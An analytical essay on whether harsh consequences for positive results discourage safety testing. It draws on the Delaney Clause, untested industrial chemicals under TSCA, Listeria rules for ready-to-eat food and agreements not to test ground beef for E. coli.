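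The respondents had a stake in the law, and they knew that a committee advising on the clause would read their answers. When asked to rank seven or eight options for changing the law, none ranked leaving it alone higher than fifth. Answers that made the clause look burdensome therefore deserve less weight, including the general view that it added 12 to 24 months to the development of a pesticide like the hypothetical one. The estimate that approval was nearly impossible is more believable, but mostly because it matches the text of the law.

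The answers that did not help the companies' case are more telling. Most companies said that replacing the clause with a standard that weighed risks, or risks and benefits, would not affect how much work they put into discovering new pesticides. If the clause had been seriously distorting their research, they would probably have said so here. Most did predict less discovery work if Congress extended the clause to raw crops, and those that gave figures put the drop at 35 to 100 percent. But they were forecasting the effects of a law they wanted to prevent, and the forecast concerned how many pesticides they would develop, not how carefully they would test them.

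### How FDA avoided making findings

The evidence that FDA avoided findings that would trigger the clause is much better than the evidence that companies did. Merrill, who took part in some of the decisions, describes how the agency tried for more than ten years to keep the clause from applying to substances whose risks it thought trivial. FDA rarely disputed that the test rats had tumours, and usually argued that some other condition of the clause was not met.

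One such condition was that the carcinogen had to be a food additive. In the 1970s, industrial chemicals called PCBs, which cause cancer in animals, were turning up in fish, and a literal reading of the clause might have made all the contaminated fish illegal. FDA decided that a contaminant could not be an additive because it served no purpose in the food. It later used a related argument for impurities in dyes. The dye Green No. 6 contained traces of a carcinogen, but animals that ate the dye did not get cancer. FDA had usually rejected such dyes, but it now held that the clause applied only to the dye as a whole. It estimated the cancer risk from the impurity at between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 150 million, and approved the dye. In 1984 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning for a related dye, Green No. 5.

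For lead acetate, a colouring in hair dye, the dispute was over which tests counted. Lead acetate clearly causes cancer in rats and mice that eat it, and FDA's own measurements showed that tiny amounts pass through the scalp. But the clause has a separate provision for colours that are not swallowed, under which only tests "appropriate" for judging that kind of use count. FDA decided that the feeding studies were not appropriate, mainly because a user would absorb less than a millionth of a gram a day, adding under 1 percent to the lead already in the body, and because the cancer risk was about one in a million. As Merrill points out, neither fact has much to do with whether a test is appropriate. FDA rejected the same argument when the industry made it for Red No. 19 a few years later.

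The National Academies found that EPA apparently counted any tumour, benign or malignant, as cancer when it applied the clause to pesticides, while FDA apparently counted only malignant ones. A substance that caused only benign tumours in rats could therefore trigger the clause at EPA but not at FDA.

FDA went furthest with Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which companies used in drugs and cosmetics for the skin. In 1986 it acknowledged that both dyes caused cancer in animals and approved them anyway. It put the highest lifetime risk at 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one, and claimed an inherent power to disregard such small risks. Justice Department lawyers, who had to defend the decision, reportedly disliked that argument and pressed FDA to change it. In March 1987, a few days before the government's brief was due, FDA withdrew its statements that the dyes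 "induce cancer". The government still admitted that the dyes had given some test animals cancer, but it now argued that they did not induce cancer in the sense of the clause, because they would almost certainly not cause it at doses like those people receive. The appeals court gave the retraction no weight and overturned both approvals that October.

Merrill also guesses that FDA was probably readier to conclude from tests that an additive caused cancer if the additive was new than if it was familiar. This fits awkwardly with his 1978 remark that industry usually failed to persuade FDA that an additive had not caused the tumours in a study. FDA may have become more flexible between the two statements, as its confidence in risk estimates grew.

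Between the early 1970s and 1987, a company whose product turned out to be a weak carcinogen had a fair chance that FDA would find a way to keep it on the market. In practice it faced something closer to a graded rule, which would have made companies less afraid of testing. The cosmetics industry acted on this by giving FDA detailed estimates of the risk from the two dyes, which would have been a pointless expense if a tumour in a rat had been enough to ban them.

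The clause probably did little to reduce cancer testing of new additives and pesticides, because their makers generally had to test them anyway. It may well have reduced testing of older ingredients, especially GRAS substances, because companies had a strong incentive not to test them and the gaps in the data were enormous. But the size of any reduction is unknown, because nobody has separated the clause's effect from the effects of cost, indifference and the lack of any order to test. The clause's effect on disputes over what counts as a finding that a substance causes cancer is far better documented, because FDA published its reasons each time.

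## Why were most industrial chemicals sold without toxicity tests?

Industrial chemicals are the solvents, plastics ingredients and other substances that fall outside the laws on food, drugs and pesticides. They make a useful comparison with food additives because the Delaney Clause never covered them. Since 1976 the main American law on industrial chemicals has been the Toxic Substances Control Act, which directs EPA to act against "unreasonable" risks. In the 1980s the courts took this to mean that EPA must weigh a chemical's risks against the cost of controlling it, which made the rule graded rather than zero-tolerance, and rather weak. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down even EPA's ban on most asbestos products. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to fear that one rat study showing harm would end their sales.

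GAO (1980), Congress's audit office, found that the act had not led to a test of any chemical in its first four years, and that basic data were lacking for most of the 55,000 chemicals in use. This suggests that the threat of a ban is not the main thing that keeps firms from testing, because these firms faced little such threat and should otherwise have tested fairly freely.

### How Congress dropped the duty to test

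*To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces the lack of tests to bargaining over the law. The first draft, which White House environmental advisers circulated in 1970, would have required companies to show that a new chemical met government test standards before selling it. Commerce Department lawyers removed that requirement before the bill reached Congress. A senator put it back, and the chemical industry's trade association objected that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000. The House and Senate passed different versions, and the bill failed in two successive Congresses.

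The toxic substances bill revived in 1975, after the pesticide Kepone poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory. This time industry representatives worked out the details with Congress and won their main concessions on testing. Under the act that President Ford signed in October 1976, the maker of a new chemical had to notify EPA ninety days before starting production. It had to include any safety data it already had or could reasonably obtain, but it did not have to run any tests.

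For the roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market, EPA could require tests only by issuing a formal rule, which could take years and cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars. In most cases EPA first had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. The legal scholar Mary Lyndon calls this a Catch-22, because EPA needed evidence of harm before it could require companies to look for it. This description is slightly too strong, because the act also let EPA order tests of poorly studied chemicals to which many people might be exposed. But EPA had to support that claim too, and in 1987 a court sent back one of its test rules for lack of evidence about exposure. By 1989, according to Wagner, EPA had received complete test data on six chemicals. Between 1976 and 2009 it issued test rules for only about 200 chemicals.

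The act was much stricter about what a company already knew. Anyone who obtained information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* says Congress was responding to companies that had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. EPA interpreted the duty to cover a significant increase in tumours in an animal study, even if the tumours were benign. The company was not supposed to discount the result by weighing it against other evidence.

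### The cheap test that companies left out

By the time the act passed, Bruce Ames had developed a test that was much cheaper than animal studies, so the high cost of those studies does not fully explain why most chemicals went untested. The Ames test shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, a sign that it might cause cancer. Supporters of the act hoped that tests like this would make it possible to screen every chemical. According to a 1976 report in *Science*, chemical companies were already using the Ames test routinely on potential products. Testing laboratories expanded because they expected much more work, but it never came.

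In 1979, EPA tried to specify what a notice for a new chemical should contain and proposed to reject notices that left out required information. A Dow Chemical executive, speaking for the industry, told Congress that the act nowhere required manufacturers to perform particular tests. In 1982, under the Reagan administration, EPA gave up trying to standardise the data.

At a Senate hearing in 1983, Michael Gough of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment testified that only 17 percent of the notices reported any mutation tests and that most contained no toxicity information, though over 90 percent included required details such as the chemical's identity and expected production. A bacterial test cost $1,000 to $2,000, and when a senator asked whether money was the obstacle, Gough said he did not think cost was the reason.

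The lawyer Kevin Gaynor had suggested another reason in 1977. EPA needed only to show that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk before ordering more tests, and a positive Ames test might be enough to show that. A study that Creager cites found that about 20 percent of commercial chemicals tested positive for mutagenicity, and in 1982 a fuller set of animal studies cost between $300,000 and $700,000. If one positive result in ten led to an order for $500,000 of further tests, the Ames test would add $10,000 to a firm's expected costs, at least five times the test's own price. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but even a much lower one would raise the expected cost of running the test considerably above its price.

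Firms had reason to avoid testing even without the threat of a ban. Steven Jellinek, who ran EPA's toxic substances office at the time, recalled that nobody would walk away from a major existing chemical because of a positive mutation test. For new chemicals, EPA imposed restrictions after about a tenth of the notices, mostly labels, workplace precautions or limits on use. When it had no test data, it usually predicted a chemical's effects from its structure. A firm that submitted no tests could therefore expect to start selling without restrictions, whereas a bad result would give EPA a reason to examine the chemical more closely.

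The firms behind the other 83 percent of notices reported no result, and most of them had probably not run the test. Some may have run it and illegally withheld a positive result. But a firm with a negative result had little reason to withhold it, because it would have reassured EPA and the firm was required to submit it anyway.

Creager reports that drug companies used the same kinds of tests almost universally and generally dropped candidates that tested positive. FDA required the data before it would approve a drug. The study that found mutagenicity in 20 percent of commercial chemicals found it in 7 percent of marketed drugs. People swallow drugs, and a successful drug is worth a great deal to its maker, so drug companies might have done more testing even without FDA. But the price of the test can't explain the difference.

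### Why an untested product is hard to sue over

Wagner's explanation begins with lawsuits, which chemical companies also have to consider. Someone who develops cancer decades after working with a solvent can win damages in an American court only by showing that the solvent more likely than not caused the cancer. Courts disagree about which studies to accept, but all require some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of injury, and for most chemicals no such research exists.

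Victims are in a poor position to produce evidence that a chemical harmed them. By the mid-1990s an animal cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million, and a study of exposed people might take longer than the law allows for bringing a claim. Government laboratories had run animal cancer studies on only 308 substances by 1987. So if the manufacturer doesn't study a chemical, probably nobody will, and the victim has no case. Wagner accepts that experiments can't answer some questions, such as exactly how a result in rats carries over to people. She objects that courts also make victims bear the burden of "preventable" gaps in the evidence, which the manufacturer could have filled with ordinary laboratory tests.

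A company that tests may make its position worse. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research met the best standards of its time but still missed a hazard. But the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue and may pick a state without that defence. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that the research fell a little short. The company then loses its protection, and its own study becomes evidence against it. On Wagner's account, a company that tests and carries on selling can expect to pay more than one that never tested.

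Her argument applies mainly to common diseases that develop slowly. If a cleaning fluid burns people's hands, they know the cause. People can also sometimes trace a very rare disease to its cause, as they did with the liver cancer in vinyl chloride workers. Ordinary lung or bladder cancer is hard to trace to a chemical without research, so if no one does the research, the manufacturer is fairly safe from liability.

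Wagner compared patents with safety studies for 43 chemicals to see what companies were investing in. A chemical typically appeared in ten to a thousand times as many patents as published toxicity studies. The number of patents was almost unrelated to the number of long-term animal studies (a correlation of 0.09). Manufacturers were evidently finding new uses for these chemicals without a matching effort to learn whether they were safe. But Wagner deliberately chose from chemicals with little safety information, so the sample can't show what was normal. Patents correlated more strongly with epidemiological studies, at 0.6, which may mean that researchers eventually study the chemicals that many people encounter.

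Wagner concedes that no one could prove that liability rules caused manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards. Courts in every state had put the burden of proof on victims for more than a century, so it would be hard to find a place or period with a different rule for comparison.

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) extends the argument from lawsuits to regulation, where firms face restrictions if a test finds harm but get little reward if it doesn't. If one maker of a solvent pays to show that the solvent is safe, every other maker can use the result. The firm that paid gets only part of the benefit of a good result, but a bad one may expose it to lawsuits.

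### What companies had in their files

Some of the missing studies did exist. By the early 1990s, EPA had found that some companies had seen serious effects in animals but decided, after weighing the rest of the evidence, that they did not need to report them. Companies complained that EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies, since they could be fined for each one they found.

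EPA answered with a one-time amnesty. Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that searched its files would pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other unreported study, up to a total of $1 million. The deadline was October 1991, but in a second notice EPA (1991) allowed extensions for companies with many records.

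Companies handed over about 11,000 studies under the amnesty, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, according to a 1996 item in the *National Law Journal* that Wagner cites. The response shows that the threat of penalties had discouraged companies from disclosing what they knew. It also shows that public data were missing both because companies had not studied some chemicals and because they had not reported studies of others. In 1997 Wagner thought widespread secret testing was unlikely, because courts had punished firms so heavily when their private research was discovered. The amnesty suggests that there was more unreported research than she supposed.

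Not all of the 11,000 studies revealed hidden dangers, though. A company paid $6,000 per study up to a limit of $1 million, which it reached with its 167th study, so any further studies were free. If it left out a study that EPA later judged reportable, it faced the ordinary penalties. A large company therefore had good reason to send in anything doubtful. Companies may also have failed to report some studies earlier because they honestly disagreed with EPA about when an animal result indicates a substantial risk.

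These studies were too few to fill the gap. Even if each had covered a different chemical, they would have covered fewer than a quarter of the about 48,500 industrial chemicals in commerce, with only one study for each.

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device not covered by the chemicals law, shows how a company can go from neglecting safety tests to concealing their results. Its maker, A.H. Robins, did very little safety testing and did not begin a two-year study in baboons until eight months after sales started. One of eight baboons died and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus, but the company never gave doctors the results. If the law had punished only concealment, Robins would have been better off never studying the baboons. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, therefore argues that liability should make companies investigate risks they have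 deliberately ignored, as well as disclose those they know about.

### Fear, cost and indifference

In 1997 Wagner wrote that no toxicity research was available for over 80 percent of chemicals in commerce. Her figure comes from the 1984 academy study that also counted untested food additives. It is slightly high, because the study's estimates for three groups of industrial chemicals average 79 percent when weighted by group size.

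| Group | Number of chemicals | No toxicity information (%) | Enough for a complete health assessment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 1,815 | 25 | 18 |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 3,350 | 38 | 10 |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46 | 5 |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56 | 2 |
| Industrial, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78 | 0 |
| Industrial, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76 | 0 |
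| Industrial, production unknown | 21,752 | 82 | 0 |

In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported that the public had no access to basic toxicity tests for more than 70 percent of the 3,000 top-selling chemicals. According to Creager, EPA and the industry's trade association checked and concluded that over 90 percent of high-production chemicals lacked publicly available health data. These counts cover only what was public, so they can't be compared directly with the 1984 figures. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* describes the voluntary programme that followed in 1998, in which companies supplied basic data on high-volume chemicals. Creager reports that the programme was never finished.

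In 2016 Congress amended the act to require more toxicity data on high-volume chemicals. The amended law also lets EPA order tests it needs for a risk evaluation without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous, which removes much of the Catch-22. In 2021 Creager wrote that it was not yet clear whether the reform would lead to much more testing, and that toxicity data were still unavailable for most of the 85,000 chemicals on the market.

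Wagner says liability rules were only partly responsible for the lack of testing. Animal studies were also expensive, the law seldom required them, and customers mostly assumed that products were safe. She cites a study of nine companies in which several departments shared the work of designing a product, so managers could easily assume that somebody else had checked its safety. As with food additives, the large number of untested chemicals therefore does not prove that companies avoided testing because they feared the results.

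Cost explains the missing animal studies much better than the missing Ames tests. It also fits poorly with the production figures, because a company can spread the price of a study over more sales of a high-volume chemical, yet those chemicals weren't tested more. Indifference is harder to rule out, since a company that doesn't care about a result has no reason to spend even $2,000 on a test. The best evidence against pure indifference is that companies were already using the Ames test for their own purposes before the act, and that they fought to keep EPA from requiring it. But they had other reasons to fight, since a testing requirement brings delay and paperwork even to firms with harmless products. The case for strategic ignorance is therefore fairly good for cheap screens and weak for expensive studies, and nobody knows how much of the missing testing it explains.

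Food additives had considerably fewer testing gaps than industrial chemicals, even though only the additives were subject to the Delaney Clause. The fact that people eat additives may alone have led companies to study them more. But if the harshness of the consequence had mattered most, additives should have been tested less. The difference makes more sense if the main factor was whether a company could sell without testing. A company that could might avoid testing even when a bad result would not bring a ban, because the result could still lead to a more expensive study or a lawsuit, and a good result brought little benefit. A ban gives firms more reason to avoid testing, but replacing it with a graded rule will not necessarily make them test if they are still free not to.

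## Do food companies test less because a positive result costs so much?

A chemical company may have to decide only once whether to run a cancer study, but a food factory has to decide about testing every day because dangerous bacteria can get in on any shift. After a positive result, the factory usually loses a batch of food rather than the whole product, and cleaning often removes the cause, so food companies should have less reason to fear testing than the sweetener maker did. A positive result can be far more expensive if the food has already shipped and has to be recalled, and people in the industry often say that fear of this keeps companies from testing. They say this mostly about *Listeria monocytogenes* in ready-to-eat food and *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef.

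### Two limits for *Listeria*

*Listeria monocytogenes* lives in soil, water and factory drains, and it can grow in a refrigerator. Cooking kills it, so the danger comes mainly from food eaten raw, or food that a factory cooks and then slices or packs on a contaminated surface. Infection is rare but often fatal, especially for newborns, old people and people with weak immune systems. The bacterium causes about 1,600 illnesses and 260 deaths a year in the United States, according to government estimates in a 2016 article in Quality Assurance Magazine.

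In the United States, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, enforces the rules for meat and poultry, and FDA enforces those for most other food. In *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2003), FSIS said it regarded ready-to-eat food containing any amount of the bacterium as adulterated, which means that nobody may sell it. People eat such food without doing anything to kill the bacterium first, and FSIS can't routinely tell who will eat it. FDA has had a similar policy for cooked ready-to-eat food since the 1990s.

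The American zero-tolerance rule for *Listeria* means that none may be detected in a sample, typically of 25 grams. Canada, Australia and the European Union allow up to 100 colony-forming units per gram in some foods, according to an opinion article in Food Quality and Safety. A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump of cells that can grow into a visible colony. A 25-gram sample at that limit would contain 2,500 of them, while in the United States a single one is enough to condemn the food if the test detects it.

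The European rule is looser than the American one only in some cases. According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024), only food with more than 100 units per gram is potentially harmful to most consumers, but infants and people with weakened immune defences should not be exposed to the bacterium at any concentration. For ready-to-eat food that is not made for these groups and in which the bacterium can grow, the limit of 100 applies only if the producer has satisfied the authorities that the count will stay below 100 until the end of the food's shelf life. Otherwise, the limit is "not detected in 25 g".

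Until 1 July 2026, this stricter limit applied only while the food was under the producer's control. It now applies throughout the food's shelf life, including in shops. The Commission justified the change partly by citing a 15.9 percent rise in European listeriosis cases between 2021 and 2022. The Irish food regulator, the FSAI, expects that more products may now break the rules. It also warns in *What is Listeria monocytogenes* that a company must have its evidence before anyone finds the bacterium, rather than try to produce it during the incident.

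The European rule therefore gives producers a reason to study their food. A cheesemaker that has shown that *Listeria* grows slowly in its cheese gets the looser limit instead of the zero tolerance that applies without a study. An unfavourable study might force the company to shorten the cheese's shelf life, but would otherwise leave it under the same strict limit as before. However, this incentive applies to studies of how the bacterium grows and doesn't directly reward a company for swabbing its equipment every week.

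### What a positive result sets off

Swabbing matters because testing the food itself can easily miss rare contamination. The genus *Listeria* has at least seven species, but *L. monocytogenes* causes nearly all the human disease. The harmless species live in the same damp places, so factories often test for any *Listeria* as an indicator organism, a sign that *L. monocytogenes* could be there too.

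The steps after a positive result depend on where the factory found the bacterium and whether the laboratory identified the species. The table lists the main steps that FDA's draft guidance *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-To-Eat Foods* (2017) recommends for food in which the bacterium can grow.

| Where the factory finds it | Any species of *Listeria* | *L. monocytogenes* |
|---|---|---|
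| Drain or wall near the production line | Clean and retest, then search for the source if it comes back | Much the same, since FDA sees little value in identifying the species here |
| Surface that touches food | Clean, retest and investigate. Hold and test food after a second positive, and stop production after a third | Reprocess, divert or destroy the batch, and consider a recall |
| Finished food | Identify the species or treat it as *L. monocytogenes* | Reprocess, divert or destroy the batch, check other batches, and consider a recall |

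A positive on a drain requires little more than some cleaning, while one on a slicer can lose the company a day's production. FDA's earlier draft, from 2008, made this difference much larger. A company that found any *Listeria* on a surface that touches food had to identify the species or assume it was the dangerous one, and had to hold the food in the meantime. FSIS let a meat plant clean the surface and carry on without identifying the species.

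An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one swab in ten from a slicer finds some *Listeria*, and that one in five of those is *L. monocytogenes*. Cleaning and retesting costs $2,000, holding a day's food during identification costs $10,000, and destroying the food costs $200,000. Each slicer swab then adds an expected $200 to the plant's costs under FSIS's approach and $5,200 under FDA's 2008 draft. A drain swab with the same chance of finding *Listeria* adds $200 under either. A company under the FDA draft would therefore have had a strong reason to swab drains instead of the slicer, even though the slicer touches the food.

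FSIS's approach also has a drawback. In the example, one slicer swab in fifty picks up *L. monocytogenes* that no one identifies, and the plant may sell the food that touched that slicer. FDA's draft would have kept this food off the market, but only if the factory swabbed its slicers.

According to the article in Quality Assurance Magazine, FDA's policy discouraged companies from swabbing surfaces that touch food. Its authors worked for trade associations that wanted FDA to copy FSIS, so they had an interest in saying this. But they also quote FDA's own announcement for a 2015 meeting, in which the agency said it was "concerned" that its recommendation "may have discouraged the development of robust *Listeria* control programs". FDA had little reason to invent a fault in its own policy. Still, the agency was describing only a possible effect, and the article gives no figures for how often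 companies swabbed.

In the 2017 draft, FDA no longer expected companies to identify the species after every positive on a food-contact surface. It left companies to specify in advance when they would do so, and said identification matters more for riskier foods. It also told them to expect an occasional positive and to swab different places if their results were always negative.

Companies may still have a reason not to learn which species they have found. An article in *Food Quality and Safety* claims that this is why they have their laboratories test only for *Listeria* in general. It also says that few want to sequence the bacterium's genome, because the sequence might match one from a hospital patient and connect the factory to an illness. The article offers no data, and there is an innocent reason to use the general test. FDA recommends it because it detects more of the conditions in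 which the dangerous species could live. A reluctance to sequence would be harder to explain innocently, since a match would help a company find out whether its food was making people ill.

### The 2003 rule for meat and poultry

FSIS had tried to require testing directly. In 1998, a *Listeria* outbreak from hot dogs and possibly deli meats caused 101 reported illnesses, 15 adult deaths and 6 stillbirths or miscarriages. Another, in 2000, came from sliced turkey. In 2001 FSIS proposed requiring plants without specific *Listeria* controls in their safety plans to swab surfaces that touch food. Large plants would have taken at least four swabs per production line each month, small plants at least two, and very small plants at least one.

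Some commenters objected that plants already testing more often than the proposed frequency might cut back, fearing that positives would lead to unwarranted enforcement. In its 2003 rule, FSIS agreed that a fixed frequency "might discourage some establishments" that were making strong efforts and testing regularly. It dropped the idea partly for that reason and partly because, in its computer model of deli-meat production, the proposed swabbing reduced contamination only slightly, while combinations of measures worked much better.

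The final rule lets a plant choose how to control the bacterium in food that it exposes to the factory environment after cooking:

- The plant can kill the bacterium after that exposure, for example by heating the packaged food, and also use an ingredient or process that limits its growth. The rule does not specifically require surface swabs, though the plant must show that its controls work.
- The plant can use just one of these measures. If it only limits growth, it must also swab surfaces that touch food.
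- The plant can rely on cleaning alone. It must then swab those surfaces and explain why it swabs often enough. FSIS also tests these plants more often itself.

A plant that makes hot dogs or deli meat and relies on cleaning alone faces the strictest rules. If a swab finds any *Listeria* on a surface that touches food, the plant must clean the surface and swab it again. If the second swab is also positive, the plant must hold the food it makes until the surface tests negative. It may release the held food once enough samples of it have tested negative for *L. monocytogenes*.

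The rule thus added a graded response before the zero-tolerance one. Finding a harmless species leads first to cleaning and then to holding food, and only *L. monocytogenes* makes the food adulterated. FSIS had proposed that plants test their food after the first positive swab, but it dropped that proposal too. Plants must show their verification results to inspectors on request, so they can't simply keep bad results to themselves.

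Finding *L. monocytogenes* itself was still expensive after the change. Food that has touched a surface with the bacterium is adulterated, and the plant has to reprocess it in a way that kills the bacterium before selling it. Some plants apparently thought they could instead release the food if further tests on it were negative, but FSIS's *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2015) made clear that they could not. With the invented numbers above, if a meat plant can't reprocess the food, a swab that tests specifically for *L. monocytogenes* would add about $4,000 to its expected costs, compared with $200 for the general test, even though the general test is five times as likely to be positive.

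### Contamination and illness after 2003

FSIS concluded that the rule had worked. The share of its own product samples containing *L. monocytogenes* fell 55 percent, from 0.76 percent in 2003 to 0.34 percent in 2013. This doesn't show that plants were testing more, since some could have improved by heating packaged food or adding growth inhibitors, which the rule also encouraged. There is also no comparison group of similar plants that stayed under the old policy.

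FSIS's samples may also have made plants look cleaner than they usually were. Food Safety News' *Food Makers Told Not to Change Routines for Listeria Tests* describes a 2011 notice in which FSIS complained that plants were changing their routines when inspectors came to sample. Some used more sanitiser only on the day of the test. Others cut more than two hours of production from an eight-hour shift, avoided riskier products such as sliced meat, or didn't run a machine that had previously tested positive. FSIS told inspectors to reschedule the sampling if a plant had no good reason for such a change, and warned that it might suspend inspection, which would halt production.

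Most plants had routine sampling only about once every four years, so being unusually careful on the day took little extra effort. The effect was much the same as choosing an insensitive test. The news report doesn't give the number of plants that did this, so it is hard to know how much the figures were distorted. If plants behaved this way as often in 2003 as in 2013, the real decline could still have been about as large as the measured one. FSIS also planned to do more of its sampling at plants with weaker controls, which would tend to raise the share of positives and hide some of the improvement.

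Illness rates are less encouraging about the 2003 rule, but they also count against the strongest criticism of zero tolerance. FSIS reports that listeriosis fell by 44 percent between 1989 and 1993, while the agencies were emphasising zero tolerance and helping plants improve their procedures, and by another 38 percent between 1996 and 2002, to 0.27 cases per 100,000 people. These declines would be surprising if fear of positive results had stopped companies from controlling the bacterium. But they don't show that zero tolerance caused the improvement, or that a different limit would have done worse.

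In 2013, ten years after the new rule, the rate was still 0.26. FSIS had linked nearly half of listeriosis cases to meat and poultry. If illnesses from those foods had fallen in proportion to the share of contaminated samples, the overall rate would have fallen by about a quarter, to roughly 0.20. But other foods also cause listeriosis, and cantaloupes from one farm caused 147 illnesses in 2011. The share of positive samples is also a crude measure of danger because it does not measure how many bacteria were in the food when people ate it.

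The 2024 outbreak from Boar's Head deli meat, which killed ten people, happened under the 2003 rule. Over the previous year, inspectors had repeatedly reported mould, insects and dripping condensation at the company's plant in Jarratt, Virginia. Those reports are good evidence of poor sanitation and slow enforcement, but they don't cover how often the company swabbed its equipment, so they don't show whether it was avoiding positive results.

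### What the trade bodies say

Trade bodies make much stronger claims about testing than the regulators do. In *Consequences of Listeria monocytogenes zero tolerance/Not Detected in 25g policy*, the Chilled Food Association says that American companies test less finished food because they fear recalls, that they don't normally test food-contact surfaces for *L. monocytogenes*, and that some agree not to test raw materials. It predicts that companies under zero tolerance will mostly swab places that don't touch food. This matches the incentives in the slicer example, but the association gives no data on how often anyone tests. It was also arguing to keep the European limit of 100, so it had a reason to make the American system look bad.

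The American Frozen Food Institute (AFFI), a trade group, complains of nearly the opposite. *Creating a Science-Based Policy for Listeria*, its paper, says that zero tolerance makes companies focus on testing finished products when they should be preventing contamination. Listeria can't grow in frozen food, and AFFI wants the FDA to allow a limit such as 100 colony-forming units per gram for low-risk products.

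Both complaints could be true of different companies. A frozen-food maker whose customers demand test results might test every batch, while a salad maker whose products have a short shelf life can't wait for laboratory results and might prefer not to know. But neither group shows that its description is typical, and both want the same change in the law, so their agreement is weak evidence that zero tolerance interferes with the search for *Listeria* inside factories. The regulators' concessions in 2003 and 2015 deserve more weight, even though they were much more cautious.

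### Agreements not to test beef

The evidence about ground beef is more direct because a company official explained why the company gave up tests. *E. coli* O157:H7 lives in cattle and can contaminate meat during slaughter. A few cells can make a person ill, and some victims suffer kidney failure. In 1994, after an outbreak at Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children, the U.S. government banned the sale of ground beef containing the bacterium.

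Grinders often make hamburger from trimmings that they buy from several slaughterhouses. Officials at two large grinding companies told Michael Moss of the *New York Times* that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who made an unwritten agreement not to test the shipments for *E. coli*. His October 2009 article is republished on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *The New York Times, by Michael Moss and members of the Staff* (2010).

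Timothy Biela, one of the officials, was the food safety officer at American Foodservice, which ground 365 million pounds of hamburger a year. He said his company had stopped testing trimmings a decade earlier because slaughterhouses would not sell to it otherwise. "If I test and it's positive, I put them in a regulatory situation," he said. His company would have to tell the government, which would trace the meat back to the supplier.

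Biela's account is fairly credible because it made his own company look bad. He admitted that a large producer had given up a safety test to protect its supplies, and he blamed the consequences of a positive result rather than the price of the test. He may have wanted to shift responsibility to the slaughterhouses, but he could have done that without saying that his company had stopped testing.

The slaughterhouses have a clear motive, because one slaughterhouse may sell the same day's trimmings to many grinders, and a positive test at one grinder could lead to a recall from all of them. If nobody tests until the meat is ground, it may be impossible to tell who supplied the contaminated part. That happened in May 2007, when the meat company Cargill found *E. coli* in its finished hamburger. Cargill told investigators that it could not identify the supplier because it had already mixed the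 ingredients. Later that year, Cargill hamburgers caused an outbreak that made an estimated 940 people ill. One batch contained meat from Nebraska, Texas, South Dakota and Uruguay.

Suppose a slaughterhouse would lose $500,000 in a recall if a grinder found *E. coli* in its trimmings, and $2 million if investigators traced an outbreak to it. These figures are invented. If investigators had a 5 percent chance of tracing the contaminated meat, the slaughterhouse would expect to lose $100,000 without a test, so it would prefer that the grinder not test. It would prefer a test only if the chance of being traced were above 25 percent. Mixing meat from several suppliers keeps that chance low.

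Costco was one of the few large producers that tested trimmings before grinding them. It started after its hamburger made a woman ill in 1998. Its food safety director told Moss that Tyson, one of the largest beef companies, would not supply Costco because Tyson did not want Costco to test. A Tyson spokesman would not discuss the accusation, but said the company did not and could not prohibit grinders from testing. He also said that Tyson already tested its trimmings, so a second test was unnecessary.

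*Costco to Buy and Test Tyson Trim* (Flynn, 2009) reported that Tyson agreed, soon after the article appeared, to sell to Costco without restricting its tests. This suggests a real obstacle had existed, though it doesn't prove that Tyson had a general policy against testing. Costco was also an unusually powerful customer. A smaller grinder would have found it harder to insist on testing, particularly since three companies controlled about 80 percent of the American beef market.

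In November 2009, Moss reported that a deadly outbreak had come from a producer that stopped testing ingredients years earlier under pressure from suppliers, according to an extract on Marler Clark's *New York Times* page. The producer was AFA Foods, whose subsidiary Fairbank Farms had recalled about 545,699 pounds of ground beef, as CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of E. coli O157:H7 Infections Associated with Beef* (2009) records. AFA appears to be a newer name for the company Biela worked for, so this is probably more detail about the same decision, not independent evidence of another agreement. The outbreak suggests the harm that decision may have caused, although an ingredient test could still have missed the contamination.

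We don't know how common the agreements were. The Department of Agriculture surveyed more than 2,000 plants after the 2007 Cargill outbreak, and only 6 percent of grinders said they tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year. A lobbyist for the largest meat processors said that slaughterhouses with aggressive testing programmes found *E. coli* in up to 1 or 2 percent of their trimmings. At a 1 percent rate, a grinder running four tests a year would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding any. The lobbyist also said that some slaughterhouses implicated in outbreaks had never found it.

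These figures are consistent with pressure from suppliers, but there are other explanations. Small processors complained about the cost of testing, and grinders could reasonably think that their suppliers had already tested the meat. The survey also found that half of the grinders did not test their finished ground beef. Suppliers had less reason to object to those tests, because a positive result in mixed meat was much harder to trace to any one of them. Grinders that skipped them may have wanted to save money or to avoid a recall of their own hamburger, but we can't tell which from the survey.

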